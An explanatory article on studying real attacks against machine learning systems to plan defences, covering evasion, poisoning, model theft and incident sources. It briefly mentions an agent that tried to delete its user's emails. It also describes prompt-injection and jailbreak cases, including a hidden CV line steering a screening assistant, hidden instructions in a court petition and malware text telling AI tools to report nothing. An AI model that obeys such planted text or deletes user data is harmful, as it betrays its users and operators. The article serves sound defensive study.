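# Using reports of real attacks to design defences for machine learning systems

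## Attacks on machine learning systems and the reports they leave

Machine learning systems filter spam, check identity documents, block malicious web pages and run chatbots that can read a user's mail. People attack them, often for money. An attack on a machine learning system is a deliberate attempt to make it fail, or to make it act against the interest of its operator or its users. This excludes a scammer who uses AI to clone a voice, because the target is a person. Some attacks leave a record in a news story, a public incident database, a company's logs or a scan of the web, which engineers can study before they design the next defence. Aviation engineers have long used crash reports this way, but the comparison is limited because attackers change their methods once a defence starts working.

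Criminals use phishing pages, which are fake login pages, to collect passwords. Some copy the look of a real company's site but blur the logo slightly, so that a person still recognises it but software that reads text in images cannot make out the company's name. A security company's detector takes a screenshot of the page and runs several image classifiers on it, which identify the logo, compare the page with genuine ones and look for a login form. The blurred logo leaves the detector with a middling score, which is too low to justify blocking the page but high enough that a human analyst has to review it. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, found blurred logos like this in a commercial detector's logs, in a study of 100 evasive phishing pages. Attackers still use such tricks. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness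 and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, show a fake Facebook login with the name in capitals and a different font, and *TraceScope* (2026) reports that detectors built around logos caught at most about 12% of the phishing pages that displayed no logo.

The blur is a perturbation, a change an attacker makes to an input. The strategy is the general method behind the perturbation, which here is to make the company's name hard for software to read. Cropping or stretching the logo would serve the same strategy. Each classifier is a model, a function that a computer has learned from examples. The machine learning system is the whole product around the models, including the screenshot tool, the score thresholds and the analyst. An attack can fool a model and still fail against the system if the analyst catches the page. An attack can also succeed against the system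 without fooling a model. For example, some attacks on image recognition exploit the step that resizes a picture before the model receives it, so the model correctly labels a different image from the one the user submitted.

### Kinds of attack

The blurred logo is an example of evasion, which means changing an input so that a trained model misjudges it. Spammers were doing this long before attacks on image classifiers became a concern. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes how they misspelt words that filters treat as suspicious and added harmless words to their messages.

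Poisoning is tampering with the data a model learns from. A spam filter that keeps learning from new mail is an obvious target. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes campaigns from around 2016 in which attackers sent millions of emails to distort what Gmail's filter learned, so that their later malicious mail would get through.

Model theft means copying a model, or building something that behaves like it, by sending it inputs and collecting the outputs. A firm might pay for access to a rival's image-labelling service, submit many pictures and train its own model on the labels that come back. Even an inexact copy saves the thief the cost of development and gives an attacker a model to practise on before attacking the original.

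Two further kinds of attack are specific to language models. Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because these models take in instructions and data through the same channel, so a sentence in a document can act as a command. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the text in content that the model will read later. For example, a job applicant might hide a line of white text in a CV telling the screening assistant to recommend the candidate. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model break its own rules, and the attacker is usually the user. NIST cites a jailbreak in which the user draws a forbidden term with keyboard characters, and a chatbot that censors the plain word still supplies the harmful information.

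### Threat models, and what the attacker can see

A threat model describes the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. The phisher's goal is to keep a page unblocked long enough for people to type in their passwords. Biggio and Roli would call this an integrity violation, because the attacker wants the detector to give wrong answers on certain inputs and doesn't mind if it works normally on the rest. An attacker who wanted to make the detector useless to its customers would have an availability goal, and one who wanted private information about the system or its data would have a privacy goal.

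The phisher has complete control over the page and presumably none over the detector's code or training data. The page still has to fool people, so blurring the logo beyond recognition would defeat the purpose. Malware authors work under a similar constraint, since a disguised program must still do its damage.

Researchers classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its training data, the design of the model and its parameters (the numbers set during training). In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing of this but can often submit inputs and observe the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall between the two. Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker knows some things, such as what task the system performs and roughly which features of the input it relies on.

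Phishers can learn less than most attackers about the system they are trying to evade. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, a phisher can find out the detector's verdict only by subscribing to the security company's product, visiting their own phishing page and waiting to see whether it appears on a blocklist. The researchers describe something similar at Facebook, where spam has to pass checks for automation, illegitimate account access and unusual activity before any model judges the content. A blocked spammer typically cannot tell which layer caught the spam.

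*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) derives the attacker's strategy by assuming a rational attacker, specifying the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, and computing the best attack that follows from them. Readers of incident reports have to work in the opposite direction, because the reports often show the strategy but leave the attacker's goal and knowledge to be inferred.

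### What a gradient-based attack computes

A gradient-based attack uses the model's own mathematics to find the most damaging small change to an input. To a computer an image is a long list of numbers, one or more per pixel. During training, engineers score the model's mistakes with a formula called the loss, which is high when the model is wrong. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is another list of the same length. Each entry gives the rate at which the error would grow if that one pixel became slightly brighter; a negative entry means that darkening the pixel would increase the error. The attacker brightens or darkens every pixel accordingly, all at once and all by the same tiny amount. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, wrote this as

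$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

where x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters, J the loss and ε the most that any pixel may change. The sign function keeps the direction of each entry and discards its size.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain that changes too small to notice can matter because their effects add up. The simplest kind of model multiplies each pixel by a weight and sums the results. If the attack changes each pixel's brightness by ε, and the model has n pixels and weights of average size m, the sum shifts by ε × m × n. For an image of 10,000 pixels, weights averaging 0.05 and a brightness change of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the shift is 5, although each pixel contributes only a tiny part of it. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, leaving a shift of around 0.05 if the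 weights are all of similar size. Neural networks are more complicated, but for small changes to the input they behave enough like a weighted sum for the method to work on them.

A simple model that told handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% before the attack and 99% after it, with an ε of 0.25, at which people can still read the digits. On GoogLeNet, a neural network for recognising objects in photographs, an ε of 0.007 was enough to change the label of an image. That is about the smallest step in brightness that an ordinary image file can store. Later versions of the attack take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each one. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) says this produces better results than a single large step.

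An attacker needs white-box access to compute the gradient directly. Without it, an attacker can estimate the gradient by submitting slightly different inputs and observing how the scores change. NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also compute the attack on a substitute model, and it often works on the real one too. The phisher gets no score back, so he can't estimate the gradient this way. He could still use a substitute model, but that takes much more work than blurring a logo.

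Nicholas Carlini's list of papers on adversarial examples, the inputs that these attacks produce, had 13,697 entries when it stopped updating in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. Security is only part of the reason for this interest. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) adds that a deliberate search for failures finds rare ones that random testing misses. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have about a 0.1% chance of catching it. Carlini and colleagues also see adversarial examples as a measure of how far machine perception still differs from human perception, since a change that doesn't mislead a person can make an accurate model no better than guessing. Convenience is probably another reason, because fixing ε, the limit on the size of the change, lets laboratories express robustness as a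 number and compare results. Carlini and colleagues grant that such a limit matches real threats poorly, but they still find it useful to have a well-defined problem to work on.

### Attack, demonstration, flaw and accident

The word "incident" covers several quite different events, and a team that counts them together will misjudge its risks.

People who attack machine learning systems have their own motives. According to US federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man wore various wigs to get fake driver's licences past the face recognition service ID.me, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. He wore the wigs to get money, not to make a point about face recognition.

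In a demonstration, researchers break a system to show that it can be done. One group trained a model to imitate the email protection sold by the security company Proofpoint, then used it to evade the product. NIST notes that this and several similar demonstrations "did not result in attacks in the wild". Demonstrations are weak evidence of what criminals will try, because researchers have reason to prefer new methods and criminals have reason to prefer cheap ones. Demonstrations and real attacks are easy to confuse because they are often listed together. ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques and cases maintained by the non-profit organisation MITRE, includes both the Proofpoint demonstration and a real poisoning of VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. In 2026, MITRE added a filter that lets users separate emerging techniques from mature ones (MITRE, 2026).

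A vulnerability record is a published description of a flaw, such as a vendor's announcement that its document assistant obeyed instructions hidden in attachments and that an update fixes the problem. An incident report records an event that happened to a deployed system. As far as anyone can tell, a flaw with no known exploitation is only a weakness, but the lack of known exploitation may mean either that nobody tried to exploit the flaw or that nobody was looking for attacks.

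An accident is a failure that no one intended. The phishing detector also gave uncertain verdicts on pages that were unusual only because they had a logo or background unlike anything in its training data. These pages look the same as deliberate evasions on a list of uncertain verdicts.

Public databases tend to mix these events because they define incidents by harm, not intent. The AI Incident Database, a large volunteer-built collection, counts any "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system, as quoted in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), and has a separate category, "issue", for harm that might happen. The OECD reserves "incident" for cases where harm occurred. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists whether to count unrealised harm among the points on which definitions still disagree. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) makes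 the distinction that matters most to a defender: safety work protects outsiders from the AI system, while security work protects the system from malicious outsiders, so security reports need more information about the attacker.

*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) sorted 133 incidents that the AI Incident Database recorded between May and November 2025. It classed 81 of them as misuse and 36 as unreliable output. Some misuse involves a jailbreak, but people can also misuse a model that is working as its maker intended, so neither figure is a count of attacks on machine learning systems.

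### What to test first

A team can test only some attacks. The engineers who run the phishing detector could spend the next month collecting blurred, cropped and stretched logos and measuring how many get through. Or they could spend the month building a gradient-based attack on their own classifiers, to which they have white-box access even if no criminal does. They have to decide which to do first, and how much past attacks should influence that choice.

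The history of spam helps show why this is hard. Biggio and Roli report that spammers moved on from misspelling words in 2005 and began putting their text inside images, where text filters could not read it. Defenders responded with software that extracts text from images and with fingerprints of known spam images. Spammers then added random noise to the images, and defenders trained new classifiers on visual features. A team working from its own logs in 2004 would have found many misspelt words to test against but no image spam.

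One answer is to test systems against the attacks that attackers actually use. Apruzzese and colleagues lean towards this, as do Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, who had full access to deployed systems with millions of users and judged unsophisticated attacks more probable in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020). Carlini and colleagues instead argue that anyone evaluating a defence should test the worst that attackers could do, by assuming an opponent who knows exactly how the defence works and has designed the attack to beat it.

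## Where incident data comes from

### Logs and review queues

The engineers who run the phishing detector should begin with their own records. Their logs record what attackers did to this particular system, and can include attacks that nobody outside the company has noticed. The analysts' review queue is often the most useful part. Apruzzese and colleagues drew their 100 evasive phishing pages from a similar queue, looking only at the 40 web domains that phishers targeted most in July 2022. The detector had marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 screenshots to find 100 that might be deliberate evasions, or about one in 46.

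The queue leaves out the attacks that worked best, because the detector lets through any phishing page with a low enough score and no analyst looks at it. Engineers may learn about some of these pages later, from customers whose passwords were stolen or from another company's blocklist. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, calls user complaints and bug reports "incident analogues" because they serve some of the same purposes as incident reports without using the word "harm" (McGregor, 2026, in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*).

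Where a team logs activity in the system also affects which attacks it records. At Facebook, for example, a log kept only at the model that judges content would not include spam that earlier checks had stopped. Facebook may respond to an attack by banning the user, removing the post, showing a CAPTCHA or waiting to see what happens, and an engineer who later wants to know why an attacker changed tactics will need to know which response the attacker met.

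Language models need more detailed logs. Participants at a May 2026 NIST workshop on AI incidents, which drew more than 400 people, warned that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and user identities may miss a prompt injection, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. A model may also give different outputs under similar conditions, so investigators often can't reproduce an incident. When an incident happens, the team therefore has to save the model's version, the actions it took and everything it read, including any web page or attachment.

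Unlike almost all public sources, logs contain the total number of inputs. The number of attacks is harder to get, because someone has to recognise each one. But the team can estimate how many attacks the detector missed by manually checking a random sample of the pages it let through.

### Public databases of harm

A team's own logs show only attacks on its own product, and a new product has no logs yet. The AI Incident Database is the obvious public source to try next. McGregor started work on it in 2018 with aviation safety in mind. US airlines must by law report accidents, but AI companies had no equivalent duty. The database's *Initial Collection Methodology* says the collection consists of incidents notorious enough for the popular or research press to cover, and advises readers to treat it as representative only of "public incidents".

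The database held over 1,600 reports in August 2022. By March 2026 it had 5,499 reports about 1,366 incidents, according to figures from a tracker at MIT cited in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026). That is about four reports per incident, so counting reports overstates the number of incidents. The newest incident number at the end of July 2026 was 1618 (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2026).

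Few of these incidents are attacks on machine learning systems. When Apruzzese and colleagues searched the database in August 2022, "evasion" returned 2 results and "adversarial machine learning" returned 6. These searches probably missed some attacks, since journalists don't use security researchers' terms. In one incident added between May and July 2026, a petition to a Brazilian labour court contained hidden instructions meant to manipulate an AI tool called Galileu. In another, a message in Morse code reportedly got a trading bot to transfer $200,000 in tokens. In a third, people reportedly used Meta's AI support bot to take over well-known Instagram accounts. None of the three incident titles contains either 2022 search term. A team will find more attacks by searching for everyday words such as "tricked", "bypassed" or "hidden text", and for the names of products similar to its own.

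Even with better searches, attacks on machine learning systems would be a small minority of the incidents. Deepfakes featured in 179 of the 346 incidents that the database logged for 2025, according to a Cybernews count reported by TechRound. Atherton sorted the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 by theme, putting 27 under scams and impersonation, 25 under political influence, and only 11 under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. That last group includes a case with no attacker, in which an agent tried to delete its user's emails.

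A newer count, published on the Japanese IT news site @IT in *安全なAIモデルを使っても安心できない 攻撃者が狙う「AIの外側」*, uses a different collection, the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards. The monitor gathers news stories and sorts them partly by software. The article classes about 240 of the roughly 9,900 entries from August 2024 to August 2026, or 2%, as attacks on AI systems, and it could confirm actual damage in only some of those. The confirmed cases are concentrated in the second year. The monitor has no category for attacks on AI, so the 2% depends on one writer's judgement. By early December 2026 the monitor listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards, including a lawsuit over the use of a product database to train ChatGPT.

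Neither collection can show whether attacks are becoming more common. Atherton warns that clusters in the AI Incident Database partly reflect what its editors were researching. At least 15 of the 148 newly added incidents concern Kosovo, because Atherton read about manipulated election videos there and worked backwards through the local press. Incidents can also enter the database long after they happen, as with a February 2023 failure of Google's earthquake alerts in the same batch.

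The entries also contain little technical detail. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, examines how companies and other parties responded to incidents, because press coverage did not adequately explain what went wrong. The database's editors had tried to fill this gap by collecting official responses from the companies involved, but very few companies had made any. Krawczyk and colleagues add that the fields for an attacker's intent and the cause of a failure are optional, and contributors fill them in inconsistently. A team that filters on those fields will miss relevant cases, so it has to read the reports themselves. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page offers full-text search, a download of the whole database and a chart of how long each incident took to reach the press.

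AIAAIC, an independent repository of AI incidents and controversies, also relies largely on published accounts. It is a useful second place to search, but the same event often appears in both collections, so a team that adds their totals will count it twice.

### Why companies keep incidents to themselves

The companies that run AI systems know most about the attacks on them. McGregor hoped they would contribute to a shared collection, but admits that eight years later this has mostly not happened. McGregor thinks the main reason is liability, since an opposing lawyer would want to find a detailed, honest account of how a product harmed someone. In March 2026 a jury held Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits awaiting the result. McGregor still advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into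 engineering requirements.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 now require companies to report certain incidents to the authorities. McGregor wrote in June 2026 that these duties cover only the most serious or safety-critical cases, and that nobody had built the infrastructure to collect, analyse and distribute the reports at scale. A phishing page that slips past a detector, for example, is unlikely to be serious enough to report. Defenders therefore can't count on either law for public data on attacks. A bill introduced in the US Congress that month, H.R. 9333, would define terms such as "security incident" and "misuse" and create a path to federal reporting. McGregor would like governments to start with security incidents, because governments already have decades of practice in collecting reports of software flaws.

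### Vulnerability records

The main public list of software flaws is CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which MITRE runs for the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA. GitHub publishes its own advisories, with IDs beginning with GHSA, and OSV (Open Source Vulnerabilities) gathers advisories about open-source packages from many publishers. All three are free, and an engineer can automatically check every software library in a product against them.

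A typical CVE record gives the affected versions, the nature of the flaw and the fix. It often doesn't show whether anyone has exploited the flaw, so it is worth checking CISA's separate catalogue of vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. CVE records suit some weaknesses much better than others. A document assistant that follows hidden instructions fits well, because it is a product with a vendor and a version number. People don't normally file a record for a classifier that misclassifies blurred logos, because that is a general weakness with no obvious patch.

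The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) attempts to cover flaws of both kinds, but it is small. Krawczyk and colleagues counted 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports on its website. One 2025 report describes a language model that gave biased ratings to the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" for countries such as India and Iraq. Someone had pointed out this bias on Twitter roughly three years earlier, in March 2022, and no attacker was involved. Other entries are more relevant to security. *Position* (2024), a proposal for a common way to describe AI security incidents, cites AVID entries on malicious software components and bypassed malware detectors as evidence of attacks on real systems. Anyone who uses entries this way should check whether each one involves a criminal or only a researcher who found a weakness.

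### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE ATLAS is the public source that comes closest to what a defender needs. It is a matrix with the attacker's aims, called tactics, across the top and the techniques for achieving them underneath. Each case study lists the techniques used in one attack, in the order the attacker used them. An engineer can ask at each step whether the company's own monitoring would have detected the attack.

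ATLAS grew from 33 case studies and 66 techniques in September 2025 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025) to 57 case studies and about 101 techniques in the May 2026 release (CyberDefenders, *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*). Some of this growth came from a project with 16 companies, mostly banks, security vendors and large technology firms, that produced more than 20 new case studies and deliberately expanded the coverage of language models and agents (Cunningham and Dotter, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, 2026). The increase in cases about agents therefore doesn't prove that attacks involving agents have increased at the same rate.

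The opening example from CyberDefenders, a training company, is an exercise, although the company describes the case studies as real attacks on real systems. In 2020 Microsoft's red team, employees who attack the company's systems to test them, targeted a model that decided who could have cloud computing resources. They sent it enough queries to build a working copy, searched the copy for inputs it handled badly, and used those inputs to make the original approve requests it should have refused. Real users did attack Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, feeding it coordinated abuse that it learned from. Microsoft withdrew it within about a day.

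Since September 2025 the ATLAS data file has included a label for the evidence behind each technique. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. A team can download the file and start with the realized techniques. The label applies only to the technique, though, so a case study that includes a realized technique may still describe an exercise.

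Other people's statistics about ATLAS also need checking. Krawczyk and colleagues cite an analysis of 500 attacks from a "MITRE ATLAS AI Model Vulnerabilities Dataset", in which 53.6% targeted the model itself. ATLAS had only 57 case studies in May 2026, so most of the 500 records must have come from somewhere else, and the percentage means little until their source is known.

MITRE also runs a private exchange called AI Incident Sharing, which it launched in 2024. Anyone can submit an incident, and MITRE then considers the sender's organisation for membership of a trusted group that receives anonymised reports (MITRE). A company worried about liability may find it easier to submit an incident here than to disclose it publicly. Only members see the reports, so a team may have to submit an incident of its own before it can see anyone else's.

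### Exploit round-ups and scans of the web

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, issues periodic round-ups of exploits against generative AI systems. They are quick to read and useful for learning about new techniques soon after they appear. But editors choose the cases and have good reason to prefer striking ones to common ones, so the proportion of prompt injections in a round-up, for example, is not a reliable estimate of their proportion among all attacks.

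Researchers can also look for attacks before anyone reports them. When an attacker plants instructions on a public web page for language models to read, a researcher's crawler can usually read them too. The researcher downloads many pages, searches them for phrases addressed to AI systems and checks the matches by hand. This finds attacks that no victim noticed, including ones that failed. Because the researcher knows how many pages were searched, they can also say how common such text is on that part of the web. The crawler can't reach emails, private documents or pages behind a login. Finding an instruction also doesn't prove that any model obeyed it, or that whoever wrote it meant harm.

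### Asking practitioners

Some attacks never reach the press or the web, but researchers can learn about them by asking the people who build the systems. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), using an anonymous questionnaire with 32 questions. They recruited first from their own contacts and then by direct message in online communities, including one for users of a toolkit for testing models against attacks. They began with an open question about security challenges to avoid suggesting specific attacks. They then asked whether respondents had ever experienced a circumvention of their AI-based workflows, products or systems, and invited those who said yes to describe it.

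Twenty-four people, or 17.3%, said yes, but only five of them, 3.6% of the sample, described attacks on machine learning. Four others described ordinary security problems, such as someone hijacking the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Six described data breaches, which the researchers assumed had nothing to do with machine learning, and nine gave too little information to classify.

Three of the five described evasion. One said that job seekers were spamming a recruitment system to improve their chances. The other two described image recognition errors that sent autonomous vehicles on dangerous paths, but doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. The remaining two of the five described poisoning. One was vague, but the other was unusually specific and said that workers hired to label training data felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the labels. Without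 the two vehicle cases, the share falls to about 2%.

The true figure could easily be higher. Answering a later question about a different kind of attack, one participant mentioned users who tested comments on a spam filter to see what it would catch and then told others how to get past it. This is a clear example of probing a filter to evade it, but it isn't among the five. People can only report attacks they noticed and recognised as attacks, and fewer than a third of the sample said they knew about attacks on machine learning. About 40% worked at organisations that were still developing their models or getting them into production, so many had little for an attacker to target. One person declined to take part because of confidentiality.

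Other features of the survey could bias the figure in the opposite direction. People interested in security are more likely to join a community about testing models against attacks, and perhaps more likely to answer questions about it. Someone who remembers a strange failure may also describe it as an attack. One participant reported something "kind of like a poisoning attack" that turned out to be a badly configured filter. With five cases, a few such judgements in either direction would change the result considerably. The survey also predates ChatGPT, so it isn't useful evidence on prompt injection. It is still good evidence that some attacks get no press coverage, and few teams would have thought to test for the sabotaged labels.

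### Attack competitions

In a public competition, the organisers invite people to attack a system, then record what the attackers do. The organisers of the 2020 MLSEC contest first asked defenders to submit malware detectors that caught at least 90% of malware, raised false alarms on at most 1% of harmless files and returned a result within five seconds. Attackers then received 50 malicious programs and could change them in any way that kept them working. They could submit a program to a detector and see its estimate of how likely the program was to be malicious.

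According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the best detector stopped 77% of the malware that contestants submitted. The winning attackers got all 50 of their programs past every detector by embedding each malicious program inside another. An average can mislead a defender, because a criminal who learned the winners' method would not have faced a 77% chance of failure.

Competitions provide details that other sources lack, such as failed attempts and sometimes the contestants' own explanations of their methods. But contestants work towards a score under someone else's rules. They don't risk arrest or need to make a profit, and they usually get much better feedback than a phisher does. The records can also have gaps. For example, the organisers of a 2021 phishing contest logged submissions but not individual queries.

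### Comparing the sources

| Source | Real attacker? | Technical detail? | Total attempts known? | How delayed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own logs and review queues | Often, though intent is a guess | High, if the team saves the inputs | Total inputs, yes; attacks only by sampling | Minutes to days |
| AI Incident Database, AIAAIC, OECD monitor | In a small share of entries | Usually low | No | Days to years |
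| Reports required by law | Possibly | Not public | No | No public data to rely on |
| CVE, GHSA, OSV | Often not stated | High on the flaw, low on the attacker | No | Often until a fix is ready |
| MITRE ATLAS | Some cases; others are exercises | High, step by step | No | Varies; new release monthly |
| OWASP round-ups | Mixed | Moderate | No | Weeks to months |
| Scans of the public web | Often unclear | Full text of the planted instructions | Only for the pages searched | Depends on the age of the crawl |
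| Practitioner surveys | By the respondent's own account | Low | No | Months to years |
| Attack competitions | No, contestants | High | Mostly | Weeks to months |

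## Deciding what each report is evidence of

A team has to read each report it collects and decide what the report is evidence of. A story about a fooled face recogniser may describe a laboratory test, or a fraud in which the recogniser worked properly. It helps to ask the same six questions of every report and to accept "unknown" as an answer.

1. Did the attack reach a deployed system? Researchers at Berkeley built a copy of commercial translation services and found inputs that the copy translated wrongly or obscenely. That alone would have been a laboratory result, but some of the inputs also worked on the live Google Translate and Systran websites.
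2. Did the attacker have a real motive? MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) labels each case study an incident or an exercise, but the label doesn't settle this. One "incident" concerns Clearview AI, a face recognition company whose private code repository let anyone register an account. The person who got in was a security researcher, and MITRE describes tampering with the model only as something a criminal could have done.
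3. Did the attack succeed, and against what? In 2025 the security company Check Point found a malware prototype containing text that told AI tools to report no malware. The text didn't work on the models Check Point tried. The blurred logos did fool the model that recognises brands, but other parts of the detector flagged the pages.
4. Which component failed? The man who used wigs to get past ID.me wore the same wig in his selfie and in the photo on his forged licence. The face matcher compared two pictures of the same man and apparently matched them correctly. The failure was in accepting the licence, so a team that responded by testing its face matcher on wigs would be working on the wrong part.
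5. What did the attacker know, and how did they learn it? Researchers who got malware past the antivirus product Cylance had their own copy of it. They turned on detailed logging, worked out how the product scored files and discovered a second model that could overrule the first. A criminal could have bought the same product.
6. How strong is the evidence for each answer? The man with the wigs went to prison for fraud. Nobody has publicly identified the author of the malware prototype, and its purpose is clear only because the hidden text spells it out.

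### Eight published cases, re-examined

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, asked similar questions about eight cases that others had presented as real-world attacks. They took most of them from ATLAS and added some well-known papers. To count as real-world, an attack had to happen outside academia, to an organisation that didn't want it, and with malicious intent. They looked for six reasons to doubt that a case showed a serious risk:

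- The attacker had an easier way to get the same result.
- The attack would not serve a real attacker's goal.
- Security measures outside machine learning would largely stop it.
- It took place in a purely academic setting, with curated data and no surrounding system.
- Academics carried it out under realistic conditions, or even against a live product, but without malice.
- Outsiders disclosed it to the company, which responded. Criminals would have reason to use the attack, but may never have done so.

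| Case | Who did it | Reasons for doubt, according to Raff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Malware padded with text from trusted files, against Cylance | Researchers | Disclosed to the company |
| Copying a translation service | Researchers | Academic setting; no malice; no real goal |
| Clearview AI's exposed code and data | Researcher | Disclosed to the company |
| Hat with a printed patch that defeats face recognition | Researchers | Academic setting; no real goal; easier alternative |
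| Evading Proofpoint's spam filter | Researchers | No real goal; disclosed to the company |
| Faked videos at a Chinese tax office | Criminals | Ordinary security would have helped |
| Sound that fools a voice identity check | Researchers | Academic setting; ordinary security; no real goal |
| Bing's alleged copying of Google's results | A competitor, allegedly | None |

The most common objection, raised in four of the eight cases, was that the attack wouldn't serve a real attacker's goal. Only the tax office case clearly involved criminals. According to MITRE, they bought identity details and photos on the black market, used software to make the faces blink, and played the resulting videos to the face recognition service through a virtual camera app. They obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues would have required people to register in person and receive a cryptographic key, so that a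 convincing face was not enough.

Some of their other judgements are easier to dispute. They describe the translation attack as purely academic, although it worked on live websites. They also argue that a thief might as well build a translation service from scratch, because covering every pair of languages would mean repeating the attack more than 5,000 times. But a thief who only wants to translate between English and German would only have to copy that pair.

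### When a robust model is worth its cost

Raff and colleagues use these cases to argue against a particular remedy. A robust model is one that an attacker can't easily fool, usually because its makers trained it on attacks. This can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, and the resulting model usually makes more mistakes on normal inputs. Leaving training costs aside, the two options break even when

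$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a p = (1-A+z)\left[c_n(1-p) + c_a p\right]$$

where A is the ordinary model's accuracy, z is the accuracy that the robust model gives up, and p is the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs c<sub>n</sub> and a successful attack costs c<sub>a</sub>. The left side is the expected cost per input of the ordinary model, which every attack fools. The right side is the cost of the robust model, which attacks fool only as often as it makes ordinary mistakes.

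If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this simplifies to z = Ap. Suppose the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks. The robust model then has to be at least 94.05% accurate, which is just under one percentage point below the ordinary model.

That result depends heavily on the assumption of equal costs. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs may differ by orders of magnitude, because someone who gets a loan by mistake may repay it, while a fraudster may move the money abroad. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the robust model can lose 8.7 points and still break even. If it costs a hundred times as much, the model can lose about 48. A team therefore needs its own cost estimates before it can use the formula. The formula also overstates the benefit of robust models, because it assumes that they resist every kind of attack.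 A model trained to resist tiny changes to pixels may still fail on a cropped logo.

Training costs make robust models less attractive. If robust training adds D to the cost of each prediction, and both kinds of error cost the same, the robust model is worthwhile only when an error costs more than D/(Ap − z). In the example above, a robust model that lost half a percentage point of accuracy would be worthwhile only if each error cost more than about 222 times D.

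Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should make their models as accurate as possible and manage attacks by other means, such as account checks, hand-written rules and random audits. In their cases, robust models helped most where a breach had already exposed the model or its data, or where customers could take apart their copy of the product, as with Cylance. They also advise governments, banks and model suppliers to assess which of their models need to be robust. They recommend robustness as a long-term goal for other companies too, because attackers will turn to models once the easier routes are closed.

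The 2023 version by Raff and colleagues has the same eight cases, coded the same way. It adds that the risk ratings are for an average company and don't rule out an attack on a particular one. It also discusses the work of Apruzzese and colleagues and notes that researchers have no ready-made benchmarks for testing a whole system. Neither version includes a prompt injection case, so the paper offers little guidance on language models that read untrusted documents.

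### What missing reports can show

Raff and colleagues sometimes treat a lack of reports as a sign that attacks are rare or difficult. They say white-box attacks are hard to carry out, and that this likely explains the lack of observed attacks. They also found no cases of black-box poisoning, and speculate that this is because such attacks are difficult.

But the researchers had themselves excluded a case of black-box poisoning, the attack on Microsoft's Tay, which was carried out by people with no inside knowledge of the model. They left out any ATLAS case without a second detailed source and any attack that people carried out by hand, and gave Tay as an example of the latter. Their list also omits the VirusTotal case. MITRE records that someone used an existing tool to make variants of a ransomware file and uploaded them to VirusTotal. Several security vendors then began classifying the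 variants as ransomware, although most of the variants wouldn't run.

Excluding attacks done by hand makes some sense when deciding whether to buy a robust model, since robust training would probably have done little to protect Tay. But the same rule would exclude the wigs and probably most of the blurred logos. The eight cases therefore can't show how often people attack machine learning systems.

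Much of the argument still holds despite this objection, because it rests on what attacks require of the attacker. Someone with enough access to alter a medical scan unnoticed could more easily change the diagnosis in the patient's record. Malware authors can already hide their code with cheap packing tools. In one set of experiments that Raff and colleagues cite, attacks with imperfect knowledge of the model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attacks. These are good reasons to expect few sophisticated attacks on an average company, although the paper's ratings of each attack's likelihood are still the researchers' own judgement.

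A company can replace that judgement with a measurement by checking a random sample of predictions. Raff and colleagues recommend doing this whether or not anyone suspects an attack. If reviewers check 300 predictions and find no attacks, the company can be about 95% confident that recognisable attacks make up less than 1% of its inputs. This is much better evidence than a search of a public database that returns no results.

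### Grading the evidence

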